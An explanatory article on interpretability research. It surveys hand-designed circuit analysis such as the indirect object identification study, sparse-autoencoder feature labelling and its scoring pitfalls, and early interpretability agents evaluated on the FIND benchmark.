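# Combining human experimental flexibility with automated scale in interpretability research

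## Hand-designed experiments, automated methods and what separates them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what the parts of a trained neural network do and why the network behaves as it does. Developers choose how a network learns, but they don't write its parts themselves, and what it learns is stored in millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow.

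Interpretability researchers have mostly either designed experiments by hand or automated them. Those who work by hand can follow up on surprising results, which is slow and limits them to a few parts of a network. An automated procedure can cover millions of parts because it runs the same test on every one, but it doesn't follow up on the results. Since 2023, a few groups have tried something in between by building interpretability agents, which are language models that use tools to choose and run experiments on another model, read the results and revise their hypotheses.

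### The parts of a network

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most current language models are transformers, which process tokens in a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to these numbers.

Two kinds of machinery do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head assigns a weight to every token so far and brings in information from the tokens with large weights; researchers say that the head "attends to" those tokens, and call the full set of weights its attention pattern. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on one position at a time, transforming what is already there and often retrieving stored facts. So for each layer:

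stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The final stream is therefore a sum of contributions, which a researcher can examine or remove one by one. A component is any part that a researcher can study separately, and its activation is the number or vector it produces for a given input.

The smallest component is the neuron, a single number inside an MLP layer. Some neurons are easy to interpret. If a neuron is high on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and raising it pushes the output toward blue things, then it stands for blue. But neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, a property called polysemanticity. So researchers have looked for meaning in directions instead, which are patterns spread over many neurons. A direction that researchers treat as one unit of meaning is called a feature.

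The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation h as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list z, with one number per feature, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the left-hand term is the error of the reconstruction and the right-hand term grows with the total activation of the features. The constant λ sets the balance between them. After training, only a few entries of z differ from zero on any given token. The features come out without names, though, and somebody still has to work out what each of them stands for.

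A circuit is a set of components in a model, and the connections between them, that together carry out one task. It explains how the model gets from an input to an answer, whereas features and neurons help explain what the model represents.

### The basic tests

Researchers often start by collecting exemplars, which are dataset inputs that activate a component especially strongly. Finding them only requires running the dataset through the model and sorting the inputs by activation. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the 15 images that most activate a component of a vision model. Exemplars are useful for suggesting a hypothesis but are poor evidence for confirming it. If all 15 images show horses in fields, the component might respond to horses or to grass.

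Researchers can separate the two by editing one thing in the input and watching the activation. One example from Rott Shaham and colleagues is a picture of a horse with antelope horns added, which an ordinary photo collection would not supply.

The logit lens is a way to read a computation before it has finished. A model normally converts only the final state of its residual stream into logits, the raw scores that it gives to every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the state h at an earlier layer:

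p = softmax(W · LN(h))

Here LN is the model's last normalisation step, W is the matrix that produces the logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities. A researcher can then see, for example, at which layer the right answer becomes the most probable. Like exemplars, the lens provides only correlational evidence, because information that a researcher can decode at some layer may not affect what the model does next.

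To learn whether a component matters, researchers intervene on it. Ablation switches the component off. The crude version sets its output to zero, which can mislead, because later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual average as a sort of baseline; mean ablation puts in that average instead. Activation patching is more precise. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, takes the component's activation from one run and inserts it into the other. With M standing for some measure of performance,

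effect of the component = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

The corresponding test for a feature is steering, in which the researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of the feature's direction while the model generates text. Barez and colleagues mention a direction that pushes a model toward or away from refusing requests, and caution that even when steering with one direction works, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

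### The indirect object identification study

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study that used such tests by hand. Its five researchers, at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, wanted to know how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes one kind of sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The task suited them because a short recipe solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

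The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names and measured the logit difference, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. They also made a second dataset with the same templates but three unrelated names per sentence, so that no answer was correct. They took both the patched activations and the ablation averages from this second dataset. Averages from the original sentences would have kept some of the information they meant to remove, such as the fact that one name occurs twice.

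They then worked backwards from the output. Ordinary activation patching could not isolate a head's direct effect on the output, because changing one head also affects the output through other heads. So they devised path patching, a variant that changes a head's contribution along chosen routes and freezes the other heads at their original values. Only a few heads had a large direct effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, counting from zero) sharply reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it, which means these last two normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

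The three helpful heads attended strongly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. Two checks supported this. The more weight a head put on a name, the more it raised that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). And when the researchers passed the internal state at a name's position through a head's output weights, as if the head attended only to that position, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads Name Mover Heads.

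Why do these heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John"? An attention pattern depends on a query, computed at the position that is attending, and on keys, computed at the positions that may receive attention. "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before much information about the task is available, so its key seemed unlikely to explain the preference. Wang and colleagues therefore patched the paths from every earlier head into the Name Movers' queries. Four heads stood out. With all four patched, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so the four must normally reduce attention to "John". The paper calls them S-Inhibition Heads, where S is the subject of the sentence.

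These heads might pass on the name to avoid, or its position, or both. No existing dataset could separate the possibilities, so the researchers built one for the purpose, in six versions that crossed three states of the name signal (correct, random, swapped) with two states of the position signal (correct, reversed). A simple sum fitted the results with a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

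logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 when its signal is correct and −1 when it is inverted, and the name variable is 0 for a random name. The position signal counts more than twice as much as the name signal.

The S-Inhibition Heads carry the position of the first "John" but attend mainly to the second, so an earlier head must have moved that information there. Another round of path patching found four candidates. Two attend from the second "John" to the first, and the other two attend to the word just after the first. Wang and colleagues recognised this second pattern as the signature of induction heads, a mechanism known from earlier work that continues repeated sequences (after A B … A, it makes B more likely). Induction heads need partner heads that pass information about each token on to the next position, so the researchers looked for partners and found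 two. When they altered the position signal in the output of the four candidates, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they altered the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Altering only the name produced less than 8% of that drop.

By now every class contained several heads with the same job, and the researchers wondered whether they had missed any. When they ablated all three Name Movers together, the model should have failed, but the logit difference fell by just 5%. They repeated their first experiment on the damaged model and found that other heads had taken over the copying. They named eight of these heads Backup Name Mover Heads. In the intact model these heads do little for the task, so a single pass of patching over all 144 heads, with a cut-off for small effects, would probably have discarded them. The researchers guess that the backups come from dropout, a training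 technique that disables random parts of a network, but they did not test this.

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and keeps 87% of the model's logit difference when everything else is ablated. A stricter check removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compares the resulting logit differences. Random sets of heads and whole classes passed, but a search for the worst case found sets where the two results differed by up to 3.09, nearly the size of the model's original logit difference, so the account is still incomplete. The circuit did lead to a correct prediction that also repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence would fool the model, which then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence that repeats "John" again has no such effect. "Interpretability in the Wild" acknowledges that someone could have found this trick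 without the circuit.

Wang and colleagues do not report how many hours their study took. They say they skipped several checks on the two pairs of early heads for lack of time, and they left the MLP layers mostly unexplored, although the model cannot do the task without them. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared several such studies in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and write that this kind of work has typically taken substantial time and several researchers.

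### Flexibility and scalability

Here, flexibility means that the next test can depend on the last result and that the experimenter can invent new kinds of test. The study of GPT-2 small needed both. The search for partner heads made sense only after someone had recognised the induction pattern, and researchers created path patching and the six-version dataset only when they had a question they could not answer with the older tests.

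A method can have one of the two abilities without the other. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) reviewed several hand-made studies and found a common workflow. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the network, and patch repeatedly to remove whatever is unnecessary. They then repeat the process with a slightly different dataset or division until they are satisfied. Conmy and his colleagues automated the patching step with an algorithm that works back from the output. Each test depends on earlier results, following a rule that people wrote in advance. People still choose the question and work out what each surviving component does.

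Flexibility has drawbacks besides the time it takes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists among the weaknesses of manual work its reliance on subjective choices about which components to test, and notes that published papers rarely show the guesses and corrections behind the final interpretation. The paper on GPT-2 small is more open about this than most, and states that the cut-off used to choose the eight backup heads, an effect of 2%, was arbitrary.

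A method's scalability is how many components it explains per hour of researcher time and how uniformly it treats them. If every component has gone through the same test, a researcher can rank the results, search them, and know what the absence of a finding means. Hand-designed studies are uneven even within a single paper. Wang and colleagues tested the Name Movers at the level of their weights, but tested the heads that detect a repeated name mostly by their attention patterns.

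It is hard to combine much experimental flexibility with much scale, because each follow-up experiment needs someone to read a result and decide what to do about it. Hand-designed experiments, fixed automated procedures and agents differ in who does this. Haklay and colleagues distinguish the two automated approaches by who designs the experiments. In a fixed procedure, people define the experiments and a language model at most does the analysis, such as writing a one-shot explanation of a feature, whereas an agent designs experiments itself.

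| | Hand-designed study | Fixed procedure | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Researcher | Researcher, once for all components | Researcher |
| Tests | Researcher, one at a time | Researcher, all in advance | Agent, one round at a time, with tools from researchers |
| Reading of results | Researcher | Scoring rule or language model | Agent |
| Stopping point | Researcher, when satisfied | End of the planned tests | Agent, when it settles on an answer |

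The entry on tools matters because an agent that can only call ready-made tests can use each result to choose the next test, but can't invent a new kind of test. To do that, it must be able to combine the tools or write its own code.

The hope of getting both qualities from one system can be traced fairly precisely to April 2024, when Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and their colleagues at MIT introduced an agent called MAIA. They asked how to build tools for understanding models while "combining the flexibility of human experimentation with the scalability of automated techniques". They wrote that understanding even the most widely used models through researchers' own experiments is slow and expensive. Automatic labels, they added, are useful almost only for generating hypotheses, because they describe behaviour on a limited set of inputs and are often imprecise.

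Choosing between the two gets harder as models grow. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and, at the level of detail that Conmy and colleagues used, 32,000 connections. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that not all the heads acting directly on the output attended to the two names, which suggested a more complicated mechanism. SAEs now extract millions of features from a single large model. At ten minutes per feature, a person would need over 80 years of full-time work to examine a million of them, and even one of the detours described above would take longer than ten minutes. Barez and colleagues call manual inspection impractical at current model sizes.

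Long outputs are also hard to study, because most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token, and a modern model may write thousands before it answers. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that its researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. The company expected that handling thousands of words would require a better method and perhaps help from AI in interpreting what the method finds.

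## Labelling components with a fixed procedure

Nobody can spend ten minutes on each of a million features, but a language model can write a short description of every one. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large corpus of text or images and record the activations of each component.
2. Pick some inputs that activated the component.
3. Show them to a second model, the explainer, and ask what they have in common.
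4. Score the description by how well it predicts the component's activations on other inputs.

People choose the corpus, the rule for picking inputs, the prompt and the score in advance. This produces one-shot explanations, which researchers often call labels.

### From vision neurons to GPT-2

Early programs for labelling vision neurons needed a list of permitted labels. They compared the image regions that activated a neuron with regions already marked as "dog" or "grass" and chose the best match, so they could not find anything that was missing from the list. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, did away with the list. Their method, MILAN, takes the 15 images that most activate a neuron, with the active regions marked, and searches for the description d with the highest value of

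log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

E is the set of exemplar regions, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe them with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron. Subtracting the second term penalizes phrases that fit almost anything. At full weight, it also penalizes words like "the" and produces ungrammatical descriptions, so the researchers set its weight λ to 0.2. They estimated both probabilities with models trained on 60,000 descriptions from paid workers, three for each of 20,000 neurons.

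MILAN's descriptions matched human descriptions more closely than the older programs' did, though it described brass instruments as noodle dishes and sometimes used vague phrases like "similar color patterns". It has no fourth step. Hernandez and colleagues judged the descriptions by comparing them with human descriptions of the same exemplars, which can't reveal mistakes caused by the exemplars.

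OpenAI researchers supplied the missing step in May 2023. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the method. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and drew the explainer's examples from the 20 that activated the neuron most. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received only the explanation and a text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a:

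score = cov(s, a) / (σₛ σₐ)

It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron, and 0 if they are unrelated to it.

Bills and his colleagues also devised a causal version, ablation scoring, in which they put the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL in place of the real ones and measured how much its predictions changed:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron held at its average)

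This was too expensive to run widely, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

In its summary of the project, OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. It reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, but said most of these were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht note that the average score in layer 10 was 0.147, even on a test set weighted towards texts that strongly activate the neuron. A polysemantic neuron may have no accurate one-sentence description. SAE features looked like better candidates for labelling, and most later work on labelling language model components has focused on them.

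### Delphi, detection and fuzzing

The standard tool for labelling SAE features is Delphi, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They collected activations over 10 million tokens of web text. To label each feature, they showed the explainer model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens. Each excerpt had markers around the active tokens and was followed by a list of their activation strengths. This method can't label features that never activate on the corpus, which made up about 15% of the 131,000 features in one SAE.

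Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI replaced simulation with easier questions. An SAE feature is zero on almost every token, so the task is mainly to predict whether it is active at all. They therefore treated an explanation as a classifier, which should identify most of the texts that activate the feature (high recall) and few others (high precision).

In detection scoring, a judge model reads the explanation and five texts at a time, and answers 1 for each text that fits the explanation and 0 for each that doesn't. Fuzzing applies the same idea to tokens. Each text has some tokens marked, correctly in some texts and incorrectly in others, and the judge decides whether every marked token fits the explanation.

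The two scores can differ. Delphi explained one feature as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the judge recognised the marked word "is" as a linking verb, but only 0.43 on detection, because many sentences contain linking verbs and the explanation is too vague about which ones activate the feature.

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing explanations for a million features at $200. Scoring the explanations costs more. For 100,000 features, detection with Llama 70B as the judge costs about $590, and simulation costs $3,600 to $18,700.

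### A worked example of detection

Suppose that a feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", an example that EleutherAI uses. The test set has ten texts that activate the feature, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and ten that do not. The judge applies every explanation without mistakes. Three explanations then score as follows:

| Explanation | The ten non-activating texts | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
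|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | Any | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | Any | 6 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| The word "stop" | Random, none with "stop" | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The word "stop" | Five with "bus stop" or similar | 10 | 5 | 100% | 67% | 75% |

The overly broad explanation gets the same perfect score as the correct one when the negatives are random, but scores below the overly narrow one when they are harder.

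Random texts rarely expose an explanation that is too broad, and Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, worked out how rarely. Their example is a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation score used five strongly activating texts and five random ones. If a share p of all texts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the random texts does is

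1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

For p = 0.1% that is about one in 200, so an explanation that is half wrong would nearly always keep a perfect score.

Precision can also be much higher on a balanced test set than on the whole corpus. If a judge marks 95% of the activating texts and 5% of the others, precision on a balanced set is 95%. But most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the corpus, according to Paulo and colleagues. If one text in a thousand activates the feature, fewer than 2% of the texts that this judge marks in the whole corpus will activate it.

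### Choosing the settings

Paulo and colleagues tested several settings on more than 500 features, using 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts for each. For comparison with the medians below, explanations assigned to features at random scored 0.51. The human explanations covered only 100 features.

| Setting | Option | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
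| Number of examples | 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Number of examples | 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Number of examples | 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Choice of examples | Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Choice of examples | Random activations | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Choice of examples | Spread evenly over the range | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Explainer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Explainer | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
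| Explainer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Explainer | Human | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Adding examples stops helping at around 40, and using a better explainer stops helping at about the level of Llama 70B, whose explanations already matched people's. (In 2023, GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's.) These explainers date from 2024. A newer one might notice more in the same excerpts, but it would still see only the excerpts that the rule picked.

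The medians understate how much it matters whether the explainer sees only the strongest activations or examples from the whole range, because using the whole range helps some features and hurts others. The explainer described one feature, based on its strongest examples, as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range also included "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the broader explanation raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. Another feature's strongest examples were clearly descriptions of food, often leftovers. Weaker activations obscured this pattern, and the explainer wrote a vague sentence about prepositions and articles that lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.54. Neither choice suits both features, but a researcher who saw the vague sentence would go back and look at the strongest examples.

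Paulo and colleagues used random texts as negatives and acknowledged that this was a weakness. They suggest instead using texts that activate features with similar directions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for a feature description along similar lines. Selected activating examples alone are weak evidence. Correct predictions on unseen positive and negative texts are moderate evidence, and stronger evidence requires hard negatives, counterexamples and a description that separates the feature from similar ones. By that standard, a good detection score with random negatives is moderate evidence.

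Even the scores are partly a matter of luck. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly on two open models, each time changing the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer or the wording of the explanation. They then calculated

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

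This is close to 1 if every feature keeps its score, and close to 0 if each feature's own score varies so much that it hides the differences between features. For detection, it was above 0.8 when only the wording changed, but it fell to 0.18 on one model and 0.07 on the other with a new random draw. Fuzzing stayed below 0.35 under every change. This is a concern because Paulo and colleagues had found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.59 for detection).

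Mean detection scores were more stable. On the smaller model, they stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. But the ten features that scored highest on one draw overlapped with the top ten on the next draw about as much as chance would predict. A researcher can use detection to compare two settings over hundreds of features, as in the table above, but one run doesn't reliably identify the best-explained features.

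### What goes wrong with the labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in a mentoring programme for AI safety research, checked Delphi's explanations by hand for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They compared each explanation with one written by a person. They wanted an explanation to cover most of the feature's activations, fit into a sentence or two, hold up against attempts to disprove it, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of Delphi's 50 explanations did not meet these criteria.

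Seven explanations lacked sensitivity, which for Parkhamchuk and Payne means they were too narrow or too broad. For feature 20, Delphi gave a long list of tokens but missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks. They attribute such errors to relying on the strongest activations without examining weaker ones or texts that don't activate the feature.

Another seven explanations described the input when the feature is about the output. Feature 11 predicts that the next token will relate to applications, but Delphi described patterns in the preceding text. That explanation still scored 85.5% on detection.

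Two explanations were false. In one, Delphi explained feature 36 as "short substrings", but the feature responds to tokens that end in "u". The other three explanations were correct but hard to use. For example, the 89-word explanation of feature 44 listed markers for days of the week and ranges of times. The feature responds to dates and times in formal event announcements, and 14 words were enough to explain it.

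The overall rate of 38% is rough. With 50 features, the rate for the whole SAE could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 53%, and Parkhamchuk and Payne applied criteria they had set themselves. Delphi's usual explainer also isn't given any information about what a feature does to the output, so it could hardly have met the last criterion. Without the seven cases under that criterion, the rate is 24%. Parkhamchuk and Payne later built an agent to address all four faults.

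A fixed procedure can deal with many output features if people add one more test to it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but whose inputs have no simple description. For such features they raised the activation at the end of ten prompts, listed the tokens whose probability increased most, and asked the explainer to summarise them. To score an explanation z, they compared how likely a judge model found it after reading text generated with and without the intervention:

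score = E[log p(z | steered text)] − E[log p(z | normal text)]

Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some features that seem to have no explanation may lack only an input-based one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, likewise found that descriptions based on output tokens can substantially improve the usual ones, especially for steering. Their methods work only for features whose effect shows up in particular tokens, and the researchers call their output-based evaluation fairly noisy.

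### Testing explanations on new inputs and by intervention

Huang and colleagues had already tested how far a high score could be trusted. They took 300 GPT-2 XL neurons from the roughly 0.6% whose explanations scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit it and wrote sentences containing them. The researchers also searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether those tokens fit the explanation.

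On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the sentences that matched their explanation, and only 50% of what activated them matched it. A neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but missed "Thursday" in another. Detection takes its positive examples from texts known to activate the feature. Huang and colleagues instead generated theirs from the explanation, which helps reveal claims that are too broad.

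They then tested whether the neurons affect what the model does. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a set of neurons represents the year, then patching in their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers built two such tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, and patched the neurons with the best explanations for the concept. On most tasks this worked no better than patching randomly chosen neurons, though it did work better for numbers.

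The labels may have done poorly partly because single neurons are the wrong unit, since Huang and colleagues found no task on which patching one neuron changed the model's behaviour. But the explanations had also lost useful information about which neurons mattered. Patching worked far better when they ignored the explanations and chose neurons by how closely the activations followed the relevant tokens.

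### Unreliable features and shared labels

A feature can be unreliable even when its explanation is accurate. For example, it may activate only on texts about harmful requests but miss many of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without using explanations, so that a bad label could not be mistaken for a bad feature. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated the feature. In an SAE with a million features, 1,347 of the features they examined had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People compared the new texts that failed to activate the feature with the originals, without knowing which were which, and rated 79% of them indistinguishable, compared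 with 83% for real activating texts.

This study found 82 interpretable features with poor sensitivity out of 1,347, or 6%, although Parkhamchuk and Payne cite it as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. The true share could be higher, since Tian and colleagues had to leave out 79% of the features in this SAE, mainly ones that were too rare or did not activate on shortened texts. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider, which is a bad sign for attempts to understand larger models by adding features.

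A label may also fit many features besides its own. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found only 235 different labels among 722 features from two models. "Plural nouns" appeared 101 times, and 82.1% of the features shared their label with at least one other. The annotators' notes show that these features differ. One responds to plural nouns in algebra, while another responds to them mainly after prepositions. Detection can't reveal the problem, because the judge never sees the other features.

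People wrote these labels, which averaged three words, and many of the features came from the same area of grammar. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more often but did not test any. Delphi's explanations tend to be much longer, which should at least make exact repeats rarer. McCann's proposed remedy would work for both human-written and machine-written labels. For a feature f and a similar feature g, the judge compares a text that activates only f with one that activates only g, and has to rate the f text as the better match for f's explanation. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing.

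### Searching with labels and following up

These faults matter less when a label is only a starting point. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to search a vision model for neurons that respond to written text in images, in a task where such text was a misleading clue to the right answer. The labels narrowed thousands of neurons to a few candidates, and deleting those made the model more robust, which showed that they mattered. In a search like this, a researcher who tests a falsely labelled candidate wastes one experiment.

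Relying on a search that finds nothing is riskier than relying on one that finds a match, even though every feature has gone through the same test. If a quarter or more of the labels are faulty, a feature that detects deception may well be labelled as something else, so it won't appear in the results and nobody will follow it up.

Some of the repairs need no judgement about individual features. A program can shorten a long label, list the tokens a feature promotes, or compare a feature with its nearest neighbours, and can repeat this for a million features. Explanations that are false or have the wrong scope are harder to fix, because the right test depends on what the explanation claims. Testing "the word 'stop'" requires sentences about bus stops, while testing "short substrings" requires short tokens with different endings. If the feature does not activate on most of them, somebody has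 to think of a new explanation and new sentences to test it. Checking a causal role takes still more invention. Huang and colleagues had to find tasks that depended on each concept and that the model could already do.

Bills and his colleagues tried a small version of this in 2023. They asked GPT-4 to generate possible counterexamples to its own explanation, ran them through GPT-2 XL, and let GPT-4 revise the explanation based on the activations, which raised the scores.

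## Building an agent that designs its own experiments

An interpretability agent can keep looking for counterexamples for as long as the results justify it, and can change the kind of test as it goes. It states a hypothesis about a component, chooses inputs that could refute it, runs them, and revises the hypothesis to fit the results. It repeats these steps until no plausible rival hypothesis is left or its budget runs out.

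Choosing the inputs is the hard part. An input is worth running if two of the remaining hypotheses predict different activations for it. If a component might respond to dogs, to animals or to fur, the agent learns more from a lizard or a fur coat than from another dog.

### Four rounds on an unknown function

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built an early agent of this kind at MIT and published its transcripts. They gave GPT-4 a command that ran a hidden function on any words it chose, and asked it to work out what the function did. In one run, the function returned a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a word is associated with road transport. GPT-4 tested 25 words in four rounds:

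| Round | Responses | What the round ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | car 0.98; cat, dog, fish, tree and house below 0.002 | Animals, plants, buildings |
| 2 | bicycle 0.41; airplane 0.001; love, hate, happiness and sadness below 0.001 | Emotions; vehicles of every kind |
| 3 | bus 0.98; train 0.13; boat 0.0004; walking, running, swimming, lion and television below 0.002 | Travel by water; movement in general; machines in general |
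| 4 | motorcycle 0.95; scooter 0.54; helicopter, submarine and spaceship near 0 | Large enclosed vehicles only |

After round 1, the concept could have been almost anything true of cars. The airplane and the bicycle in round 2 were the first words to distinguish between the remaining possibilities, because both are vehicles but only the airplane has an engine. Round 4 was less efficient. The motorcycle was informative, but the helicopter, submarine and spaceship mostly repeated what the airplane and the boat had already shown.

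GPT-4 then answered that the function is selective for ground transportation vehicles. This is close but too broad, because a train is a ground vehicle and scored only 0.13. The gap between "bus" and "train" was the best clue in the run, but GPT-4 didn't follow it up by testing "tram" or "subway". It also didn't test "highway" or "traffic", which would have shown whether the function responds only to vehicles.

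In another transcript, GPT-4 ran a good experiment but misread the results. The hidden function was a smooth step that falls from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. GPT-4 tested the ends of the range, found the two levels, and then tested every whole number from −50 to 50 to locate the drop. The function returned 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, which located the drop precisely, but GPT-4 wrote that the function falls between −6 and 0.

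### Scoring against known answers

Both functions come from FIND, a benchmark of 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 on strings of text, and 275 that imitate parts of a language model. Schwettmann and colleagues generated the functions, so each function's behaviour is known. Many have complications that also occur in real networks. Some of the numeric functions are noisy, and others return random values on part of their range. Most of the string functions combine two operations, such as reversing a word and then replacing a letter.

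The 275 imitations run on Vicuna-13B, an open language model from 2023. For the 200 entity functions, Vicuna gets a word and has to answer 1 if it is related to a given concept and 0 if not. The function returns

s = p(1) / (p(0) + p(1))

where p(1) and p(0) are the probabilities that Vicuna assigns to the two answers. The average was 0.85 for words that people had associated with the concept and 0.08 for words from other concepts. Sixty of these functions respond to either of two concepts. The other 75 imitations are relation functions, which turn a country into its capital, for example, or a gemstone into its colour. Fifty of them have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for every country in South America.

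An agent has to describe the function in words, in code or in both. For numeric functions, the benchmark compares the agent's program g with the true function f at values from −128 to 128:

error = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²]

An error below 0.1 counts as a success, which is lenient towards local mistakes. The program that put the drop in the wrong place would pass with an error of about 0.04, because it agrees with the true function nearly everywhere else. The rule is much stricter for string functions, where the program's output has to match exactly on the test inputs.

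A judge model scores descriptions written in words. It reads a description and three examples, one from the real function and two from other functions, and picks the example that fits. It does this ten times per function, and guessing would score 0.33. Schwettmann and colleagues trained a version of Vicuna as the judge. Given the true description, it picked the right example more than 95% of the time, and its scores for GPT-4's descriptions closely tracked those of human judges (rank correlations of about 0.9). The researchers preferred this test to asking a model whether two descriptions agree, because GPT-4 had treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same answer.

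An incomplete description can still score well on this test. When a relation has an exception, only two of the ten examples come from the exception, so a description that leaves it out can pass the other eight. GPT-4 almost always missed the exception, yet it scored slightly higher on relations with exceptions than on those without. For string functions, the results depended heavily on the test used. GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82, but its programs were right for only 23% of the functions. Its programs were right for 33% of the numeric functions.

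### Why the starting inputs mattered

Schwettmann and colleagues compared three ways of explaining the entity and relation functions. In the first, the agent relied only on its own experiments. In the second, the model wrote a one-shot explanation from ten fixed exemplars. In the third, the agent started with those exemplars and then ran its own experiments.

| Method | Entities, GPT-4 | Entities, GPT-3.5 | Relations, GPT-4 | Relations, GPT-3.5 |
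|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Fixed exemplars | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

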